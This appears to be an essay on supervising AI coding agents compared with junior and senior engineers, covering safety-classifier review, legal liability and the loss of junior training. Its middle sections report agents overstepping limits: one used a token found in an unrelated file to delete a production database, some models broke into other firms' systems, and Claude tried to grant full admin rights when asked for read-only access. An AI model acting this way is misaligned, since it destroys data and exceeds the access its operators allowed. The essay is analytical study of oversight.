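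Judging by the head-to-head figures, having a person review commands alongside the classifier would achieve very little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the others, they would have caught about 16. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

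A manager who approves everything can still have power over her staff. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* calls a rubber stamp "powerful" when the possibility of refusal is enough to restrain the subordinate. A good senior employee often has a manager like this, who agrees to every proposal because the employee brings only proposals she would accept. An agent has no standing to lose when someone refuses its request. It may have learned in training what people tend to refuse, but a delegator who stops reading the requests can't count on that.

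Aghion and Tirole also found that a firm can benefit when a superior knows too little to interfere, because people put less work into finding good projects if they expect to be overruled. In their model, a firm does best by giving superiors slightly too many subordinates, so that they have to leave people alone. I can't see this working with AI agents, whose effort within a session shouldn't depend on how likely the delegator is to reject the result.

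A delegator who is too busy to check an agent's work loses control without getting any extra initiative from the agent. This is a reason to supervise an agent more closely than an equally able senior employee.

### Letting the agent act, and stopping it

A superior can also let a subordinate act without asking first, and reverse the decision afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Reversing a decision has drawbacks, so she does it only when letting the decision stand would be worse for her.

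As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns, or stretches of work, to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but an agent that never pauses for permission also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

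Watching an agent works better against slow mistakes than fast ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A person may have several minutes to notice that an agent is rewriting the wrong page. Deleting a table of sales takes less than a second, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't help unless someone can restore the table.

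Whether an agent's mistakes can be undone matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for reliability in 66% of the 175 answers coded, and in 59% they asked for limits on what the agent may do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to reverse its actions. One developer would happily give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". Yet only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

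The ticket company could let its agent work on a copy of the sales database, through an account that can't delete anything, and keep a log of every command. Setting this up might take a day. Properly reading 200 requests a day, at 20 seconds each, would take more than an hour, and the testers' results suggest that nobody would keep it up.

Agents sometimes stop by themselves, which saves the delegator from watching. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents stopped to ask much less often than Anthropic reported. Users in those sessions still did most of the correcting, and interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts.

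### Fifty agents and one engineer

Suppose an agent works alone for r minutes and then needs s minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep this many agents busy:

n = (r + s) / s

If each agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a supervisor's time, one supervisor can keep ten agents busy. To keep 50 busy, each agent would have to run for about four hours without help.

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon Web Services' coding agent Kiro, says a single engineer on the team may have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). The agents plan, write, review and fix code, so many of them presumably take their work from other agents rather than from the engineer. The engineer's job is mainly to divide the work beforehand and write down the team's conventions. Without that planning, Kam says, an agent produces something "locally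 optimal" that is bad for everyone else.

Kam also gives decisions more scrutiny the harder they are to reverse. Amazon calls a decision that is easy to reverse a two-way door and one that is hard to reverse a one-way door. Small add-ons for Kiro are two-way doors, and the team wants as many as possible. The way Kiro stores memories is a one-way door because customers come to rely on it, so people think about it for longer. This is another example of contingent delegation, since the engineers save their attention for the decisions that are hard to reverse.

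Fifty agents is the top of the range, on a team that builds the product and knows it unusually well. Kam gave no figures for how many faults get through. Most people run far fewer agents, and most Codex users didn't even run two tasks at once. In an eight-hour day, an engineer with 50 agents has less than ten minutes for each, which is enough to approve a plan or look into an alarm but not to read the code. No manager could supervise 50 juniors this way, though one might just be able to supervise 50 seniors, because they would bring her the problems that needed her attention.

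### Who pays for the damage

In many countries, an employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The employer chose the worker and profits from the work, so it seems fair that outsiders shouldn't bear the loss. It isn't clear that this rule extends to AI agents, since it depends on a person having committed a wrong.

The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result by different reasoning on June 9, 2026, when it held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

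The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would apply the principle widely. They think an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that a company should be as liable for a model's summaries as it would be for those of human writers. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) places the ruling in a long dispute over whether internet companies are more like telephone companies, which don't answer for what callers say, or newspapers, which answer for what they print.

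The Munich case was simple in one respect because Google had both built the model and offered it to the public. At the ticket company, one firm trains the model, another may sell the coding tool, and the ticket company gives the instructions. The ruling also concerned published statements, so it is less useful as a guide when an agent deletes a customer's records.

American law is less settled. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has declined to treat agents as independent actors. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) sums up his remarks in its title. But his remarks aren't a court ruling, and *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes responsibility for harm to consumers as wide open.

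It is also not obvious who is responsible when an agent does something nobody told it to do. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in the law after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. Members of Congress are drafting bills, while the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' warnings that existing US law may not cover such agents.

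Negligence law makes people pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose the ticket company tests its agent, limits its permissions and keeps a log, and the agent still sends one venue's sales figures to a competitor. The company could argue that it owed nothing because it had been careful, whereas it would probably have to pay if a careless employee had sent the figures. Replacing an employee with an agent could therefore move some losses from the company to outsiders, which is a strong argument for Schneier and Sanders's principle.

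### Why a junior is rarely blamed alone

Inside a company, the question is usually who should have prevented the mistake. If a junior deletes the production database in her second week, a sensible manager asks why she was able to. Somebody gave her the password, and somebody else set up the system so that one command could destroy the only copy. If the manager only blames her, the next junior will be able to do the same thing.

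*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential problem in a test environment, then found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it control of the company's cloud storage, and it deleted the volume that held the production database. Most junior employees would have asked before using a password they found by accident. But the agent could delete the data only because it could read the file and the token allowed the deletion. Brinsa thinks that calling such an agent "rogue" distracts attention from the people who gave it that power.

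Amazon similarly defended itself by blaming "user error" for an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the outage followed changes that Amazon's engineers had let its agent Kiro make. SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe* quotes the company's explanation that someone had misconfigured the access controls, and notes that the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region of mainland China. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can take a bad step that it should never have had permission to take. But Amazon sells Kiro, so "user error" is also the more convenient description for the company.

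Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes a reported Amazon plan, which the company disputes, to have senior engineers sign off on junior developers' AI-assisted changes. Such a rule would make clear who answers for a change. But if the seniors had no time to read the changes, they would take all the blame for work they controlled only formally.

A person who makes a mistake is partly responsible for it. A junior has to explain what happened and usually becomes more careful. A senior has accepted the decision as well as the work, so the delegator can fairly expect the senior to answer for it. An agent can describe what it did, but it can't repay anyone or lose its job, so the people around it bear all the responsibility. Even when the agent is very able, the delegator has much the same responsibility for its mistakes as for those of a brand-new junior.

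Developers seem to know that they must answer for the code agents write. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents reviewed agents' code independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% worried about having to answer for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

### Refusing and objecting

Part of a senior engineer's job is to say no. If the delegator wants to meet a deadline by skipping tests on a change to refunds, a senior should object, and should refuse if the danger to customers is serious enough. Aghion and Tirole think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. They need that protection because they can lose their jobs for refusing. Because of that risk, a manager tends to take a senior's refusal seriously.

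Agents refuse some orders that a frightened junior might carry out if the boss insisted. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, however much the boss insists. The boss can still switch auto mode off or run the command by hand. An employee who had refused would remember the order and could report it, but the agent's next session would start with no memory of it.

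There is less evidence that agents object to tasks that are permitted but unwise. Anthropic lists the five most common reasons Claude stops during a task, covering 92% of the stops in its sample. The most common, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. Others include asking for missing access and clarifying a vague request. Disagreement with the task isn't on the list, though offering a choice between approaches can contain a mild objection. This fits the biologists' finding that Mythos 5.1 extended their framing instead of challenging it.

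Sometimes an agent makes a mistake that a senior employee would be expected to catch in someone else's work. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to grant a role with full administrative control, and a classifier blocked the attempt.

Delegators can get more objections by asking for them. One developer whom Huang and colleagues watched told the agent to challenge his proposal. The ticket company could add a line to its instruction file telling the agent to give the best reason against any change to refunds before making it. But an agent that has to object every time will raise some weak objections, and the delegator still has to recognize any that should stop the work.

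## If agents do the junior's tasks, how do people become senior?

When the ticket company has a junior build the spreadsheet download, it gets the download and an engineer who knows more about its sales records. Economists call two goods that come out of one activity joint products, like wool and mutton. If an agent does the work, the company gets the download but no engineer who has learned from building it.

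Measured in hours of the delegator's time, this task costs 11.8 if a junior does it, 9 if a senior does and 4.05 if an agent does. The junior's figure leaves out the value of what she learns, which the costing put at 3 hours. Before agents, she was a better choice than the senior if her learning was worth more than 2.8 hours. To be a better choice than the agent, her learning has to be worth more than 7.75. Even if she learns as much from the task as juniors always did, the company now gives up far more when she does it.

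A delegator who decides one task at a time will therefore nearly always pick the agent, and each decision will look right. The loss appears years later, when the company needs someone to take charge of payments and none of its employees has ever worked on them.

### Who pays for the training

Some of what the junior learns is useful only at the ticket company, such as why venues argue about totals. Much of the rest, such as how to track down a database fault, would be useful to any employer. Becker (1994) called this kind of learning general training in *Investment in Human Capital*, first published in the 1960s. Once the junior has it, rivals will offer her what she is now worth. Her employer has to match their offers to keep her, so it gets none of the return on the training.

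People often conclude from this that firms will train too few workers. Becker's own conclusion was that the trainee pays, by accepting a lower wage:

wage during training = value of what she could produce − cost of training her

Suppose a junior could produce $90,000 worth of work a year if she spent no time learning, and training her costs $30,000, including the seniors' time. If the company pays her $60,000, it breaks even, and she recovers the $30,000 she gave up through higher pay later. As *Beyond Becker* points out, workers then get too little training only if they can't afford to pay for it, and better loans might fix that.

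If an agent does the same work so cheaply that her output is worth only $20,000, the formula gives a wage of minus $10,000, so she would have to pay the company to work there. Few 22-year-olds could afford that for several years, and this is the case where Becker's theory allows for too little training.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, who developed the model of knowledge hierarchies, describes how AI could take away the work that pays for junior staff's training. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covered her salary while she learned. If software reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for her training itself, and a rival can still hire her afterwards.

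The theory probably overstates the risk from rivals. It assumes that employers compete perfectly for workers, but an engineer may not want to move, and other companies can't easily tell how good she is. Booth and Bryan, in *Testing some predictions of human capital theory*, summarize work by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke on labor markets where employers have some power over wages. In those markets, training can raise a worker's output by more than her pay, so a firm may profit from paying for it. But the firm still loses its investment in anyone who leaves, as the retailer in the proximity study did when some of its best-taught engineers left, so each firm will probably train fewer people than would be best for the industry as a whole.

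### If agents become senior first

None of this matters much if agents can do a senior's job by the time today's juniors would be ready for it. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, modeled an expert who teaches an apprentice in return for cheap work. They found that the effect of AI depends on one ratio:

expertise leverage = value of a trained person working with AI / value of what AI produces alone

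If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. For example, if an agent alone produced work worth $50,000 a year, a trained engineer using agents would have to produce more than about $136,000. Below that level, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships.

A better agent doesn't necessarily lower the ratio, because it can also raise what the engineer produces. Kellogg Insight (2026) reports that in this model, AI makes apprenticeships less viable as it takes over more of the apprentice's tasks, but can also make advanced apprentices more productive. The important factor is how much a person adds, which still seems to be a lot. Anthropic judges that its newest models can't replace its senior researchers, and somebody has to be accountable for what agents do.

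A company has to guess whether agents will be able to do senior work by the time today's juniors would be ready for it. Suppose training a junior costs $60,000 overall, and being short of one senior in seven years would cost $300,000. The company should train her unless the chance that agents will fill the gap is above 80%. A manager who has watched time horizons double every few months could reasonably put the chance that high. But failing to train her is the harder mistake to correct. Training her unnecessarily would waste $60,000, whereas a company that finds itself short of a senior engineer can't train one in a few months and would have to hire one from another company.

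Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, an opinion essay, argues that today's gains from AI depend on experts who developed their skills before it existed. This is plausible for software, where the people who get the most out of agents can usually tell when the agent is wrong. But the next generation may not have to learn the same way, because agents could teach as well as do the work. A junior with a patient tutor available at any hour might become senior sooner.

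### What people learn when AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and would write the whole answer if asked. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

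*How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, reports that developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The developers with AI were about two minutes faster, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

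The average hides very different results. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
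| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the top and fourth rows all let the AI write the code. Those in the top row also asked follow-up questions, which took less than five extra minutes, and they scored more than twice as high. But there were only two of them, and they chose to ask questions rather than being assigned to. People who want to understand their code may learn more with any tool.

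The trial is also weaker evidence about juniors than its title suggests. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so it mostly shows how experienced developers pick up a new library in an hour. It also tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, because even working out what to ask a chat assistant makes people think about the problem.

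*Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment with similar results, in which beginners worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers suddenly switched off the AI and asked the beginners to fix a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Among those who had worked without AI, 18 of 26 succeeded, compared with 6 of 26 among those who had used it without supervision.

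Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that later groups of learners practice differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use. Its tests ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in skill, but did not establish that AI was the cause.

AI seems to teach better when it withholds complete solutions. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned programming with an ordinary assistant, with an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, or with a system that also withheld them but added a workbench for writing and running code. Learners with the workbench improved most, whether they started with much knowledge or little. The researchers were testing their own system on small groups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the finding fits Shen and Tamkin's results, in which people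 who had to get their own code working also learned more than most of those who didn't.

Someone who delegates a refund page to an agent wants the page finished, so an agent that withheld the solution to let a junior find it would be doing its job badly. Agents could probably teach juniors well, but a company shouldn't expect that to happen if it gives a junior its usual coding agent and its usual deadlines.

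### Ten juniors and an unfamiliar program

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied what engineers do with agents when they don't know the code. In the summer of 2025 they interviewed five senior engineers and asked them for a task that requires knowledge people rarely write down. They then gave the task to ten juniors, none with more than a year's full-time experience. The juniors had 30 minutes to fix a web application that froze without showing an error, using Cursor. Five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts without knowing whose they were.

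The application had three bugs. Five juniors fixed all of them, three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none. Afterwards, half of the ten rated their understanding of the code 2 out of 5, and none rated it 5. The group's average confidence in their ability to code without AI also fell.

Juniors and seniors described similar habits when working on familiar code. They knew roughly what the answer should look like, asked the agent for small changes and rejected any that touched too much of the code. On unfamiliar code, the seniors made the design decisions themselves. They asked the agent to show them the path through the code, draw a diagram or compare two designs, and often used it to confirm something they already suspected. One senior preferred to ask questions whose answers couldn't easily mislead him.

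The juniors swung between trusting the agent too much and refusing to use it. One described coding with agents as "free-falling" and imagined pressing the button over and over at work. This junior knew little about React, the library the application used, and fixed one bug by relying heavily on the agent. Another junior who knew little about React was more cautious and asked about concepts instead, but had no idea where to look and fixed none.

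A third junior had the agent fix all three bugs, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. This pattern had the highest quiz score in Shen and Tamkin's trial. It took this junior 26 minutes, while another junior who fixed two bugs and stopped took 7. Someone with a deadline might well skip the notes. Several juniors told Feng and colleagues that they would have relied on the agent less if they'd had more time.

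The comparison between the seniors and juniors is weak because the seniors mostly described their habits, while the juniors had to work under time pressure. Feng and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly. Developers who describe careful habits don't always follow them, as the interviews about security showed.

The juniors were happy to ask an AI basic questions, partly because their seniors were busy. Some of Anthropic's staff have also noticed that juniors ask them fewer questions. But the juniors still wanted to ask people about anything that depended on the company's history. One said an AI couldn't explain a decision when the reason was "sitting in someone's head". Others went to the person who had written the code, or wanted a human opinion on a complicated design. Naur thought no document could pass these things on.

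The seniors worried more about questions that juniors had stopped asking themselves. One said juniors routinely message him that something doesn't work, without suggesting a cause. Another answers juniors with questions, such as why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next. An agent could ask these questions too, but he found that current models agree too readily.

Feng and colleagues propose that teams review a few prompts along with the code. The junior would describe the problem and the expected result, pick two or three prompts that shaped the solution, and write a short explanation of the approach. A reviewer at the ticket company could then see that the junior had asked the agent to "make the totals match" without finding out why they differed, even if the code itself looked fine.

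Nobody in the study tried reviewing juniors' prompts on real work. In sessions of about 12 minutes per junior, the seniors spotted useful things, including one "prompting spiral" in which a junior kept sending new prompts without reading the answers. But one senior disliked the idea and compared it to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers look up answers. He would rather know whether the junior had read the agent's output, which a list of prompts doesn't show. Juniors may also tidy up prompts they know someone will judge. Reviewers who already can't keep up with agents' code would have more to read, so it makes sense to start with juniors and with code that matters.

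### How a hiring freeze comes back

How fast juniors learn also affects how many of them a company needs. In Friebel, Huang and colleagues' *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (2026), a model of firms that hire juniors and promote some of them, the number of seniors holds steady when promotions replace those who leave. That gives

juniors per senior = s / ((1 − j) × q)

where s is the share of seniors who leave each year, j is the share of juniors who leave, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough in a year to become senior. With s at 16%, j at 20% and q at 10%, a firm needs two juniors for every senior.

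Productivity isn't in the formula, so if AI makes everyone faster, the firm may change in size but will still need two juniors per senior in the long run. If AI instead makes juniors learn twice as fast, q rises to 20% and the firm needs only one junior per senior. An AI tutor that effective would permanently reduce the share of junior jobs, though each junior would be promoted sooner. But if juniors learn half as fast because they lean on agents, q falls to 5% and the firm needs four juniors per senior, just when it is tempted to hire fewer.

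Hiring can swing between freezes and surges before it settles into its long-run pattern. In the model, a firm whose seniors suddenly get more done has more of them than it needs, so it stops hiring juniors. A few years later it has too few people to promote and hires many juniors at once, who later become a glut of seniors. Firms do this even though they look ahead. The people who looked for their first job during the freeze are a "lost cohort", and those who come just after them benefit from the shortage. Where seniors need knowledge that only their own firm can teach, the firm also loses value because it can't make up the shortage by hiring from outside.

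This theory uses very simple firms and assumes that enough people will always want junior jobs. But it does show that a fall in junior hiring could be temporary and still do lasting damage to the people it affects.

### Are companies hiring fewer juniors?

Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have clearly fallen behind, at least in one very large set of payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used data on several million workers a month from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is therefore

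1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The employment gap for young workers was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young workers rather than firing them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

Base pay hardly changed. In Becker's theory, trainees' wages should fall when their work becomes less valuable. If companies can't or won't cut starting salaries enough, they offer fewer jobs instead, which would be consistent with steady base pay. The records leave out bonuses and shares, though, so total pay may have fallen more than they show.

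Critics have offered several other explanations. One is that companies stopped hiring because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and made borrowing expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered this in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and their August paper strengthens the reply. Jobs that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity barely changes the estimated decline, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

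Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and the correction that followed, explains at most part of the gap. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so reversing that gain explains less than half of the fall.

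Education is a more serious difficulty. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for this, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations falls from 18% to 9%. In a second sample it falls to 6%, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or a degree may indicate the kind of textbook knowledge that AI replaces, in which case controlling for it hides part of AI's effect.

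The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, where the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The results match closely for professional, information and financial services, where most software engineers would be, and differ mainly for education, health and government. So the evidence is better for office work than for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of this.

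Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, get closer to the cause by comparing companies that use generative AI with companies that don't. The latest version, from May 2026, uses the résumés of about 65 million American workers and counts a company as using generative AI if it has advertised for someone to build it into the company's work. Junior employment at these companies fell by about 9% in six quarters compared with other companies, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. Again, the main reason was slower hiring. They also found no sign that juniors at these companies were unusually sensitive to interest rates.

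The decline began in early 2023, when agents can't have been doing much of a junior's job. Even near the end of that year, GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If those companies expected too much too soon, some of the jobs may come back. A Danish study cited by Friebel and colleagues also found fewer early-career jobs, but the Danish companies that adopted AI mostly reorganized tasks without reducing staff.

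AI, or the expectation of it, has probably reduced junior hiring in office jobs, though nobody can yet say by how much. The effect of capable agents should appear mostly in the data since 2025, and the gap has kept widening over that period.

If the shortage of junior jobs also puts students off computing, companies that want to hire juniors again in a few years might not find the ready supply of candidates that Friebel and colleagues assume.

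### Ways to keep training people

The most direct remedy is to reserve some tasks for juniors. By the earlier figures, giving the spreadsheet download to a junior instead of an agent takes 7.75 more hours of the delegator's time, without counting the value of what she learns. Two such tasks add about two working days a month. The company would have to budget this time for training, because managers won't be able to justify the choice task by task.

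A junior can still use an agent on a reserved task. The junior could propose a design, let the agent write the code, and then explain to a senior why it works and what would break it. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this takes a little longer than pure delegation and that the junior learns far more, but that evidence comes from only two people, and a company would want better. This approach also requires a senior with time to listen, and the proximity study showed how much such teaching can reduce seniors' own output.

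Deliberate practice, meaning exercises aimed at a particular weakness with quick feedback, can replace some of the routine work that used to teach people by accident. Debugging is the obvious place to start, since AI users did worst on that part of the quiz. The ticket company could restore last year's refund fault on a copy of its system and have each junior find it without an agent. One of the seniors in Feng and colleagues' study said engineers have to take down the production database to learn not to do it. On a copy, juniors could make that mistake without disrupting the live system. But this kind of practice leaves out the real consequences, and a junior who has never had to phone an angry venue may not learn how much a wrong total matters.

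Other remedies change who pays. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. If a company pays $60,000 to the junior whose work is now worth $20,000 and whose training costs $30,000, it loses $70,000 a year. A refund of 90% of her whole wage would cut the loss to $16,000, which the company might accept in return for what she learns about its systems. Garicano gives no figures on whether the scheme produces better workers, and refunds this large will tempt some companies to relabel ordinary work as training.

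He also suggests that competitors could train people jointly, so that the group loses nothing when an engineer moves between them, or that governments could help pay for shorter apprenticeships. But apprenticeships can only be shorter if people learn faster. The trials of AI tutors offer some hope of that, but they tested programming exercises and didn't measure whether anyone became better at deciding which problem to solve.

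A company can at least find out whether its juniors are learning by asking each of them, every few months, to trace a fault without the agent and comparing the result with the last one. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study realized how much work had come to depend on GitHub's coding assistant when it went down for a while.
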